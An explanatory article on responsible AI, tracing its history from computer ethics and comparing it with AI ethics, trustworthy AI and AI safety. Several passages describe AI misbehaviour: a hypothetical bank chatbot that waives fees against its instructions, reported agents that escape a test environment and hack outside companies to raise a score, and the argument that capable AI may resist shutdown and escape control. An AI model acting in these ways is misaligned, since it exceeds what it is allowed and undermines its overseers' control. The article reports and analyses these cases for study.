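# Responsible AI and Ethical AI: Aims, Scope and Leading Organisations

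## What responsible AI is and how it differs from ordinary AI development

Responsible AI is the work of making artificial intelligence systems fair, safe, beneficial and accountable to the people they affect. It includes academic research, company procedures, government rules and public campaigning, and covers systems ranging from chatbots to software that scores loan applications. Many people call it ethical AI. The name dates from about 2017, but people have had the concerns behind it since the first electronic computers.

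Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, defines responsible AI as the practices and governance mechanisms that aim to make AI systems safe, fair and beneficial, and to make them perform as intended. All engineers share the last aim, but it belongs in the definition because a system can be fair without being useful. A screening tool that picked job candidates at random, for example, would treat every group alike but would not identify suitable candidates. The report adds a longer set of requirements to this definition, much like the lists of principles that governments and companies have published. They cover properties of the system itself (such as privacy), controls against attack and breakdown, and arrangements for oversight and redress.

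People often use the phrase "responsible AI" more loosely than the definition. *The Responsible AI Ecosystem* (Tollon and Vallor, 2025), a history of the field for the British research programme BRAID, identifies four senses. A university department that works on responsible AI means a research agenda, a body of knowledge and skill that draws on several disciplines. A company or government that commits itself to responsible AI is stating a governance ambition, a promise about how it will control its own conduct. A buyer who asks a supplier for responsible AI wants a kind of product, so the standard applies to the technology rather than the firm. The phrase also names a community of people, such as the scholars and practitioners whom IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute in Munich, described discussing the blind spots of their own field at that year's Responsible AI Forum.

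The term can easily apply to a company in one of these senses but not in another. A company can have a responsible AI policy, employ members of the responsible AI community and still sell a product that treats people badly. Anyone who reads that a firm "does responsible AI" has to find out which of the four senses applies.

Universities, companies, independent groups and governments all work on responsible AI. University researchers study how AI systems affect people and develop ways to test those systems. Companies write rules for their own products and employ staff to apply them. Independent groups, such as the Algorithmic Justice League in the United States and the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, investigate, publish and campaign. Governments pay for research, support technical standards and pass laws. Tollon and Vallor observe that industry has used the phrase "responsible AI" to project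 trustworthiness, government bodies to set the aims of policy, and civil society groups to demand redress for harm.

### A system that ranks job applications

Suppose a large employer receives 1,000 applications for each vacancy and wants software to pick the 100 that its recruiters will read. A development team would probably start by collecting past applications and a record of which ones the recruiters shortlisted. These are the training data, the examples from which the software will learn patterns.

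The team then sets up a model, a mathematical function with many adjustable values that takes in an application and gives out a score. The team trains the model by repeatedly adjusting those values until the high scores go to the applications that the recruiters liked. If the recruiters tended to prefer five years of experience, the adjusted values will reflect that even though nobody wrote it as a rule, and they will also reflect preferences that the recruiters would have been embarrassed to write down.

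The team then tests the model on past applications that it kept out of the training data. Developers who want to compare many models use a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with an agreed way of scoring the answers. If the test results satisfy the employer, the team deploys the model, which means using it on real applicants.

An ordinary team measures accuracy, speed and cost as it develops the system. Accuracy is the share of test applications on which the model's output matches the recruiters' judgement. Speed is the time the system needs to rank a batch, and cost is the price of running it, which the employer will compare with recruiters' wages. All three are worth measuring, and a slow, inaccurate and expensive system would serve applicants badly too.

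The test set might hold 1,000 past applications, of which the recruiters had shortlisted 100. If the model also picks 100, and 82 of its picks match theirs, it has missed 18 people the recruiters wanted and let through 18 they did not. It agrees with the recruiters on the other 964 applications, so its accuracy is 96.4%. That is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that rejected every applicant would score 90%.

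### What responsible AI adds

We can split the 100 people the recruiters shortlisted into two groups, such as men and women, or younger and older applicants.

| Group | Recruiters shortlisted | Model rejected | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| B | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Both | 100 | 18 | 18% |

The model is the same and its accuracy is still 96.4%, but it rejects good candidates from group B at five times the rate of those from group A. The ordinary measurements didn't show this because group B is small, so its errors barely affect the total.

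Even the table makes the system look better than it is, because it counts as good only the people the recruiters picked. If the recruiters used to overlook strong candidates from group B, the data records those candidates as correct rejections, and no test on that data will find them. The employer would need evidence from outside the record, such as new reviewers' assessments of a random sample of rejected applications, made without seeing the scores.

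Responsible AI also covers whose data the team used and whether those people agreed to its use, which an accuracy score does not measure. The past applicants sent in their CVs to get a job, and probably few of them expected the CVs to be used to train software. Stanford HAI counts informed consent and control over personal data as part of responsible AI, both when the data is first collected and when it is reused. It also expects an organisation to know where its data came from and whether reusing it is lawful.

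Stanford HAI illustrates human oversight with a hiring tool. The employer must have a person review every adverse decision, tell candidates that it uses AI, explain the main factors, and give candidates a clear way to ask for reconsideration and correct errors. This standard is demanding because, in the example, a person would have to review 900 rejections for each vacancy, which is the work the employer bought the software to avoid. An employer who takes the review seriously will save far less than it hoped, and otherwise the reviewer will end up approving rejections with little scrutiny. Appeals take less work, but they are nearly useless without disclosure, because candidates need to know that there is something to appeal against.

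Someone must also be accountable for errors. If a candidate shows that the ranking was wrong, the employer can blame the software supplier, and the supplier can blame the employer's records. Stanford HAI treats it as an open question whether accountability should lie with the companies that develop AI systems or the customers who buy them. Some routine measures do not depend on the answer, such as naming an owner for the system, recording who may approve a new version, and setting up a procedure for investigating complaints and compensating people.

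All of this assumes that ranking applicants by software is reasonable. Tollon and Vallor argue that a system can meet the usual requirements of fairness, accountability and transparency and still be wrong, even evil. They cite a satirical 2019 paper in which Keyes, Hutson and Durbin apply those requirements to an imaginary system for turning elderly people into nutritious slurry, which remains monstrous however well it meets them. Hiring is a less obvious case, because recruiters who must read 1,000 applications get tired and make mistakes too, and an employer that gives up the software needs another way to get from 1,000 to 100. A team that measures only accuracy, speed and cost will never consider whether the system should exist, because each of those measures presupposes that it does.

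The largest AI developers publish more results on capability than on fairness, security or truthfulness. Stanford HAI compared what developers reported for seven leading models of 2025. Almost all gave scores on capability benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair faults in real software. Most entries for fairness, security and truthfulness benchmarks were blank, and only one model, Claude Opus 4.5, had scores on more than two. Stanford HAI warns against taking the blanks as proof of neglect, since developers run internal tests but rarely publish the results in a comparable form. Fairness is also difficult to benchmark because a fairness metric, which compares a system's results between groups, may suit a hiring tool and be useless in a clinic. A developer can run a coding test once and publish the score for every customer, but who is wrongly rejected has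 to be worked out again for each use.

### The older field of computer ethics

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who helped to develop electronic computers during the Second World War, was worrying about their social effects in the 1940s. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) he considered how computers would affect human goods such as health, freedom, security and opportunity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics* credits him with founding the field, though he gave it no name and many people at the time thought him eccentric. One of his principles of justice, which is also a reasonable test for a ranking system, was that an arrangement that is just between two people should remain just if they change places.

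Computer professionals approached the subject more practically. In the 1960s Donn Parker, a computer scientist, complained that people left their ethics at the door when they entered the computer centre. He pressed the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the American society for the profession, to adopt guidelines for professional conduct, which it did in November 1966. It issued new versions of its code in 1972, 1992 and 2018. Such codes apply to individual practitioners, and Tollon and Vallor judge that the 1990s campaign for professional responsibility had limited long-term effect, partly because software developers resisted becoming a regulated profession. The hiring example suggests a further limit. No single programmer there chooses the training data, buys the system, sets the number of rejections and hears the appeals, so the harm can still occur even when a programmer follows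 the code fully.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, asked whether there are tasks that computers should not be given even if they can perform them well. In the mid-1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords from what the user typed and turning them into questions. He was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he distinguished deciding, which is calculation that a computer can do, from choosing, which comes from judgement and belongs to human beings. He conceded that computers might reach correct decisions in courts or psychiatric clinics, but objected that they would do so "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". *The Limits of Computation*, an article on Weizenbaum and ELIZA, quotes the passage at length.

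The distinction between deciding and choosing is hard to apply to the job applications. Checking whether a candidate holds a required licence is deciding, and preferring one of two qualified people is surely choosing, but the model does both with a single score. Weizenbaum's earlier argument, from 1972, is easier to apply. He wrote that if no human being is responsible for "what the machine says", nobody has any basis for challenging it. This argument does not depend on a theory of human judgement, and it leads directly to the demand for appeals and for someone who answers for errors.

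Philosophers, meanwhile, were arguing over whether computers raised any new moral problems. In 1976 Walter Maner, who taught medical ethics at Old Dominion University in Virginia, noticed that his cases often became more complicated when computers were involved. He proposed a new subject, computer ethics, to study the problems that computers aggravate, transform or create. His colleague Deborah Johnson agreed that computers aggravate and transform moral problems but denied that they create any. Her textbook *Computer Ethics* (1985) described the issues as old ones with a new twist. People usually handle an unfamiliar problem by comparing it with a familiar one and applying the same moral intuitions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Maner replied to Johnson that some computing problems have no satisfactory comparison, so people have to work out new principles for them.

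A third philosopher, James Moor, argued in *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985) that computers cause so much trouble because they are "logically malleable", meaning that people can shape them to do anything that can be put in terms of inputs, outputs and logical steps between them. Computers therefore keep giving people new options for which nobody has made rules, a gap Moor called a policy vacuum. Often the concepts needed to make the rules are missing too. Before lawmakers can protect computer programs, for example, they have to settle whether a program is more like a text, a process or an idea that no one can own.

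Moor also pointed out that the workings of a computer are mostly invisible, and his best example is a ranking system. American Airlines promoted a reservation program called SABRE that sometimes suggested an American flight when a better one was available, and a rival airline, Braniff, sued. Even a programmer who wants no bias must decide whether to list airlines alphabetically, how many flights to show at once and how far from the requested time to search, and every choice favours some airlines over others. Deciding that recruiters will see 100 applications rather than 200 likewise favours some applicants over others.

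Moor did not oppose using computers in grave decisions, and his reasoning is a useful check on Weizenbaum's. Writing about the launch of nuclear weapons, he noted that computers are fallible but that people deciding without them may be more fallible. Similarly, anyone who wants to keep software out of hiring should compare how fallible the software and the recruiters are.

The hiring example partly supports both sides. Rejecting applicants because of their sex or age is an old wrong, as Johnson would say, and a rule against it still applies when a computer does the sorting. But a preference that no recruiter holds and no programmer wrote, and that exists only as a pattern in a model's learned parameters, is less familiar. The dispute matters in practice because employers mostly need to apply existing rules if Johnson is right, whereas somebody has to write new ones if Maner and Moor are right.

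The word "responsible" came from an approach called responsible research and innovation, which René von Schomberg and, separately, Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten set out between 2011 and 2013. The European Union adopted the approach in its research funding. For Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten, it meant looking after the future by managing today's research and new technology collectively. The approach applied to new technologies in general, and more often to synthetic biology than to AI. Its supporters wanted researchers to consider a technology's effects beyond its expected market benefits and risks, and to involve more people in assessing them. This was a large step away from professional codes because it made responsibility a matter of how a whole society steers innovation.

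Von Schomberg held that responsibility for a modern innovation has more to do with the properties of the product than with its owners and creators. Tollon and Vallor think this plays down the setting in which people use the product, and the hiring example supports them. One firm might use the ranking model to decide which applications its recruiters read first, while another might use it to reject people automatically. The product is the same in both firms, so inspecting it will not show which use is acceptable.

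### How companies took up the label

Tollon and Vallor date the label "responsible AI" to 2017, when AI companies and large consulting firms began to use it for research on aligning their products with social expectations about matters such as fairness, privacy and safety. Since then, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Meta, PwC and Accenture have produced documents on responsible AI, and several technology companies have set up teams under that name. National governments adopted the phrase soon after the companies did. The phrase remains in commercial use. The consultancy BCG, for example, advises companies to review low-risk uses of AI quickly and reserve closer scrutiny for riskier ones, partly because responsible AI staff have a reputation for slowing innovation.

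Companies could have used the term "ethical AI" instead. Academics were increasingly writing about AI and ethics, with 10 articles naming both in their titles in 2015 and 342 in 2020, by the count that Tollon and Vallor cite. Tollon and Vallor suggest that "responsible" has the advantage of sounding good without inviting further questions about what the good consists of. "Ethics" raises open-ended questions about justice and how people should live, which a company may have no interest in asking or answering. It also seems to call for expertise in values and rights. A firm can take "responsible" to mean following the right process with the right tools, such as a checklist, an impact assessment or a fairness test, which costs less because engineers can do most of it themselves.

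This is plausible, and it fits the job example. An employer could carry out every check on fairness, data and appeals and call the result responsible without once discussing whether to rank people by software. But Tollon and Vallor offer this only as a possible reason, and they argue from what the words suggest, which doesn't establish what the companies had in mind. There are also respectable reasons for choosing the word. In *Responsible AI & AI Governance*, a presentation to a workshop of the US National Academies, Baeza-Yates (2026) prefers "responsible" because ethics is a human trait and nobody should attribute it to a machine. He also rejects "trustworthy" because it puts the burden on the user and asks for trust in something that does not always work. A researcher can hold that view and still ask the awkward questions, so a company's choice of the word is weak evidence about its motives.

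## Responsible AI, AI ethics, trustworthy AI and AI safety compared

Tollon and Vallor describe how industry's label "responsible AI" soon became mixed up with older labels from academics, policymakers and non-profits, including "AI ethics" and "trustworthy AI". These terms and "AI safety" overlap, but the people who use them usually start from different questions.

| Term | Main question | Who mostly uses it | What its users tend to leave out |
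|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI | What must the people who build and use this system do, and who answers for it? | Companies, consultancies, governments | Whether anyone should build it |
| AI ethics | Is it right to build or use this system, and who gains or loses? | Philosophers, social scientists, campaigners | Instructions that an engineer can follow |
| Trustworthy AI | Does this system deserve trust? | The European Union, standards bodies | Who is supposed to trust it, and to do what |
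| AI safety | How can people prevent serious harm from AI, especially from systems they may fail to control? | AI developers, government institutes, technical researchers | Whether the people in control have good aims |

Engineers often complain that a demand from AI ethics, such as one for justice or inclusion, may be right without specifying what a programmer should change in a model. Roytburg and Miller (2025) call this complaint the scoping argument in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. The complaint is partly fair, but a demand not to build a particular system is a clear instruction.

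AI safety grew out of work by Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others on whether machines more capable than people might wipe out humanity. In 2016 the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned some of these worries into engineering problems. One was reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing the task.

According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers tend to blame a failure on a badly specified objective, whereas ethics researchers trace it to institutions whose past inequalities the software repeats on a larger scale. In the case of the software that ranked job applications and rejected good candidates from the smaller group, a safety researcher might say that the team wanted good employees but trained the model to imitate recruiters. An ethics researcher would ask why the recruiters had overlooked such candidates and who decided to treat their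 record as a guide. Both diagnoses fit, but they lead to different repairs, since a better objective will not change how the employer treats people after hiring them.

Many people now take AI safety to mean the prevention of human extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, tested that impression against published research. They searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed work up to November 2023, followed references from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 of nearly 2,800 papers. They sorted these by eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, where systems go wrong because their data is mislabelled, corrupted or unusual. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour by AI agents and included the few papers that discuss existential risk directly.

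By this count, most published safety research looks like ordinary engineering. That is partly because "robust" was one of the main search keywords, and robustness to noisy data is a standard topic in machine learning. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also left out online forums and most unreviewed papers, where much of the writing on extinction appears. Their review shows that AI safety includes a lot of everyday reliability work, but it can't be used to determine what worries the people who run safety organisations.

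### Being trusted and deserving trust

The European Union describes trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. Critics of the term object that it conflates trust with trustworthiness. Trust is an attitude people have towards a system, while trustworthiness depends on how the system and the people behind it behave.

People's trust in an AI system may not match its trustworthiness. Users of Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot ELIZA confided in it, although it understood nothing they typed. Conversely, patients may refuse a diagnostic tool that has passed every test. A company can increase trust by giving its product a warmer voice or a reassuring badge without improving the product. If the product is bad, this added trust leaves the public worse off.

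The UK government's February 2025 press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, is an example of the confusion. It promised that a revitalised testing institute would "boost public confidence in AI and drive its uptake". Good testing may well do that, but if the institute found serious faults, public confidence ought to fall. A government that judged the institute by public confidence would count that as a failure.

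Defenders of the European term can correctly reply that its definition concerns only whether a system deserves trust, so the objection applies more to how people use the word than to the definition. A difficulty remains because nobody deserves trust in general. We trust a particular person to do a particular thing, and the same system may deserve its owner's trust but not the trust of the people it is used on.

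### Two test cases

Suppose a state installs cameras that read number plates accurately in any weather, and equally well in rich and poor districts. The manufacturer documents the system fully and protects it well against hackers. The police can now look up who drove to a clinic, a mosque or a union meeting. Parts of such a system already exist. The ACLU of New Jersey's *Artificial Intelligence Threatens Our Civil Rights* (2026) describes a township that spent almost $60,000 of its opioid settlement money on automated plate readers.

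An AI safety review that checks only whether operators can control the system would find nothing wrong with police cameras that read number plates, because they do exactly what the police want. The police can also trust the cameras, though drivers have little reason to. Responsible AI gives a mixed result, because Stanford HAI's requirements on consent and personal data would count against the cameras, but a company whose programme consists of accuracy tests, bias tests and documentation would approve them. AI ethics is the only one of the four fields whose main question is whether the state should watch everybody. Greater accuracy makes that problem worse, because it lets the cameras track more people.

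Staff at AI companies sometimes call for limits on how AI is used. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, refused to let the US Department of War use its technology for domestic mass surveillance. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that workers at those two competitors then urged similar limits.

The second case is a bank's chatbot that treats customers of every background equally well. The bank has instructed it never to waive a fee without a clerk's approval, but it begins doing so, at the same rate for every group. A fairness test will not detect this, and customers may trust the chatbot more. A safety researcher would consider it a serious failure, because the bank no longer knows what the chatbot will do.

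A similar incident had much higher stakes. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, which makes this a case of reward hacking.

An ethicist would want to know what the bank had told the chatbot to do. If the bank had told it to hide customers' right to a refund, and it disclosed that right anyway, many people would think it had done the right thing. A safety researcher could agree and still be alarmed, because nobody designed the chatbot to disobey only bad instructions. Some developers now publish specifications for when a model should decline to follow an operator. Responsible AI also covers the practical question of whether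 the bank or its supplier pays for the lost fees.

### The argument that distant risks are a distraction

People in these fields now disagree about priorities. One side studies harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance, lost jobs and the pollution and power demand of data centres, while the other studies catastrophes that more capable systems might cause. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 in a conflict over a paper on large language models, is among the best-known members of the first side, and she was still arguing for that focus in Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026).

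Critics of the second group start from the premises that AI is already harming people, which hardly anyone denies, and that attention, money and expertise are limited. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reply in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that attention is not always zero-sum, since people who start to worry about one danger from AI may pay more attention to others. They concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased text from training data may do nothing to stop a system from escaping control.

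The critics also need to show that talk of extinction diverts effort from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues used newspapers, blogs and interviews to collect the ways it supposedly does so, and answered each.

| Claimed effect of talk about extinction | Reply from Swoboda and colleagues |
|---|---|
| It feeds hype and investment | Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply |
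| Technology executives dominate policy debates and press for self-regulation | Executives owe their influence to money and existing power, and many academics and civil society figures have signed the same warnings |
| Companies steer public discussion towards the future | Companies respond to present embarrassments, as Google did in 2024 when it suspended Gemini's image generator over inaccurate and biased pictures |
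| Politicians write laws for future systems | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

These replies rebut the claim that present harms no longer get attention, since in California the issue that lost was catastrophic risk. They are less convincing as evidence that no attention or money has been diverted, because showing that would require knowing how much more legislators and funders would have done for people harmed now if nobody had mentioned extinction. One of the seven authors also works at the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development, so the group has a stake in the debate.

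### The argument that the worst outcomes come first

People who give priority to preventing an AI catastrophe have to show that one could happen and that the harm would be great enough to justify that priority despite the uncertainty. Swoboda and colleagues set out the usual argument that it could. It is hard to tell a machine exactly what we want, just as King Midas's wish for a golden touch also turned his food to gold. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the machine keeps running and gains resources, so a capable machine may resist people who try to correct it or switch it off. If it can also improve itself, it may become so much better than people at planning and persuasion that they never regain control.

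Critics usually reply that people could intervene along the way. The psychologist Steven Pinker advises against building a doomsday computer in the first place, and others point out that a machine would depend on people for electricity and chips. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that this dependence would protect anyone for long, because a machine that is better than people at nearly everything would also be better at evading their control. Their objection doesn't apply to Pinker's advice, but following that advice requires somebody to take the danger seriously before the machine exists.

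The second part of the argument concerns the expected number of deaths. In a survey of machine learning researchers, the median estimate was a 5% chance that human-level AI leads to an outcome as bad as extinction. With about 8.2 billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction equals 410 million expected deaths, and a 0.1% chance equals 8.2 million. Those who also count future generations get far larger numbers.

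The probability is the weak point. There are no past cases to count, so the 5% is a guess that researchers gave when asked. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell calls the danger very unlikely and speculative. If we multiply guesses by enormous losses, almost any imagined disaster will outrank almost any documented harm. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made the complaint more bluntly, telling people to stop talking about AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply, argues instead that the worse an outcome would be, the less evidence we should need before discussing it. That is a sensible rule for deciding what to discuss, but it isn't enough for dividing a budget. A funder also needs to know how much the money would reduce the danger, and estimates of that are even less reliable than estimates of the danger itself.

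Another objection concerns who ranks the risks. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a 2024 article, accepts that existential risks deserve some attention but questions whether they should come first. It describes prioritising them as a view from wealthy countries, and points to misinformation in Kenya as a harm that predates current chatbots. This doesn't refute the arithmetic, since extinction would also kill people in Kenya, but it does raise a fair question about why people in rich countries should decide which losses everyone else must bear in the meantime.

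Concerns about present harms and existential risk may overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the political and social damage AI does now could make other catastrophes more likely. If so, someone who cares only about human survival still has a reason to work on present harms, though only on those that weaken society's ability to cope, which might not include bias in a hiring tool.

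### What the studies measured

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five news items about existential risk, five about immediate harms or five about benefits, while a control group read none. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

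Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment that concern rose by 0.18 points. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correcting for the dozens of hypotheses they were testing, Hoes and Gilardi got a p-value of 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. There was no such drop in the larger third experiment, so chance is a reasonable explanation.

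This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people forget about bias. However, the critics worried mainly about funders, regulators and newsrooms, and the experiments did not include them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating the result as evidence against distraction in individuals while leaving open how institutional agendas, funding and expertise are affected.

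Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. These were almost evenly split between the two subjects, with about a tenth covering both, so safety has not displaced ethics at these conferences. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the set. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. A chain of five or fewer co-authorships connected 16.9% of pairs made up of a safety author and an ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random.

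Roytburg and Miller call this a schism, which may be too strong. By their classification, 51% of those authors had work that matched both the safety and the ethics keywords. They also stress that a few well-connected people hold the two fields together, because the top 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields. With shuffled labels the figure is 52.9%, so most of that concentration would be there whatever the authors worked on. The comparison of connected pairs is better evidence and suggests a real but moderate separation. Co-authorship also doesn't capture links between people who read and cite each other without writing together.

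### Where the boundary stands in 2026

Stanford HAI treats the dispute as one within responsible AI. Its 2026 framework lists safety and security as two dimensions of the field, alongside fairness and privacy. Stanford HAI finds that safety institutions have grown fastest, with much of the growth in AI safety institutes, state-backed bodies that test advanced models and advise governments. It counts working institutes in Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Israel, newer ones in India and France, and others in development in four more countries. However, the dimensions of responsible AI can conflict. Stanford HAI reports that training techniques meant to improve one consistently made others worse.

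The British government, by contrast, has narrowed the scope of its AI safety work. In 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, gave its new AI Safety Institute a remit that ran from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle (2025), the minister responsible, explained in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and child sexual abuse. His own department would handle bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance.

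The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute as one of those concerned. Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, raised a different concern in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, warning that superficial checks made in the name of security could clear systems for military use before they were ready.

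This is better evidence of distraction than any survey, because a public body stopped covering bias. It fits the critics' account only partly, though. Kyle's letter mentions risks that might come from the models themselves, but most of it concerns crime and national security, which are also present dangers. People facing discrimination lost out only if the department spends less on bias than the institute would have, and Kyle's letter gives no figures.

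On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-ins by its agents, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that the signers asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatures, including that of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and by the next day there were more than 1,200. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that society might need time to adapt to some of the new capabilities.

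Civil rights writers replied that AI was already harming many people. In *AI May Threaten Humanity One Day*, Mollenkamp and Amistoso (2026) contrasted the leaders' debate about the future with the data centres that Black and Brown communities live beside now. They cited a poll in which about 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact. The ACLU of New Jersey argued that when companies advertise the world-ending potential of their products, people may lose sight of the inequality those products worsen today. In *Our Tech, Our Future*, a collection from a coalition of American civil rights groups, Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues (2026) wrote about automated hiring, where data centres are built and the surveillance of immigrants.

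The two sides want some of the same things. In May 2026, a coalition in New Jersey, which has more than 80 data centres, asked the state to pause approvals of large new ones. If enough places did that, AI companies would have less computing power to train new models, which is one way to pace development. *It's Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI* (Schlosberg and Jones, 2026), written for the environmental group Food & Water Watch, went further than the employees' letter and called for a halt to advanced AI, citing threats to the economy, democracy and the planet.

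The overlap is limited because many of the systems civil rights groups object to are neither new nor especially advanced. The plate readers in New Jersey would keep working during any pause in training larger models, and a ban on plate readers would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from leaving their test environment.

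## The principles the field has agreed on and what they leave open

People who disagree about which harms from AI matter most have published rather similar lists of principles. By 2019, Google, Amnesty International and the leaders of the G7 countries had all published ethical guidance on AI. So had the Future of Life Institute, which focuses on catastrophic risks, and the AI Now Institute, which studies present harms. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed such guidelines from around the world to find out how far they agree.

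No academic database catalogues these documents, so Jobin and colleagues started from four web pages that listed them. They ran six Google searches, checked up to 200 results for each, and followed the references in the documents they found. By 23 April 2019 they had 84 documents, 88% of them published after 2016. One researcher tagged the relevant passages, and 1,180 of the 3,457 tags concerned ethical principles. Two researchers sorted these into 11 principles and counted the documents in which each one appeared.

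| Principle | Documents (of 84) | What the count included |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Explaining decisions, disclosing how a system works |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Avoiding bias and discrimination, inclusion, redress |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | Safety, security, precaution |
| Responsibility | 60 | Accountability, legal liability, acting with integrity |
| Privacy | 47 | Protection of personal information |
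| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 | Well-being, peace, the common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | Consent, choice, self-determination |
| Trust | 28 | Trust in systems, developers or organisations |
| Sustainability | 14 | The environment, energy use |
| Dignity | 13 | Human dignity, which the documents hardly ever define |
| Solidarity | 6 | Social security, social cohesion |

No principle appeared in every document, but the top five each appeared in more than half, which Jobin and colleagues call an emerging convergence. The counts make the agreement look closer than it is, because each category covers very different demands. Data protection offices and non-profits were the main advocates of audits as a route to transparency, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. Both proposals count towards the 73 documents that mention transparency, although an audit lets outsiders look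 for faults, while a technical solution may leave the company in control of what they see.

The documents differed just as much on the other principles. Companies wrote about discrimination much less often than about fairness and bias. Few documents defined responsibility, and those that assigned it named developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry. A supplier and an employer who blame each other for a hiring tool's errors could therefore both endorse the principle of responsibility. The intended beneficiaries of AI ranged from customers to "all sentient creatures".

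The United States and Britain produced 34 of the 84 documents, and no African or South American country produced any on its own. This is partly because Jobin and colleagues included only documents in English, German, French, Italian and Greek, which excluded guidelines available only in Chinese or Spanish. A later review, *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022), covered 200 documents and sorted their contents into 17 principles, but very few of the documents came from Africa or South America. The lists are therefore better evidence of agreement among institutions in rich countries than among people everywhere.

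### Three international texts and one framework

Three international bodies have written principles that governments often cite. In 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published guidelines for trustworthy AI based on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, meaning that people can find out how a system reaches its results. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its own principles that year. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, followed with a recommendation in 2021.

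All three texts cover fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and accountability, but they differ in emphasis. The EU group wrote mainly about the properties of a system and turned its four principles into seven requirements that developers can check. The OECD's list opens with inclusive growth and well-being, so it treats the economic benefits of AI as an ethical aim. Its 2024 revision added text on misinformation and on the ability to override or shut down a system that behaves harmfully. UNESCO's recommendation is the broadest, with separate policy areas for culture, education, gender and the environment.

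Stanford HAI's 2026 framework combines these texts with technical standards. Its 14 dimensions fall into three layers: what AI systems should achieve, how people control the risks, and who is accountable.

| Layer | Dimension | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| What systems should achieve | Validity and reliability | The system does its intended job to a set standard |
| | Privacy | People keep control of their personal data |
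| | Data stewardship | The data is sound, lawful and traceable to its source |
| | Fairness and bias | Nobody suffers unjustified discrimination |
| | Transparency and auditability | People know that AI is in use, and inspectors can check how it was built |
| | Explainability | People can understand the reasons for an output |
| | Autonomy and human agency | The system does not manipulate people or take over their choices |
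| | Environmental sustainability | Developers measure and limit energy use and other environmental costs |
| | Factuality and truthfulness | Outputs are accurate and admit uncertainty |
| How people control risks | Security | Attackers cannot break into the system or misuse it |
| | Safety | Operators know what could go wrong and can deal with it |
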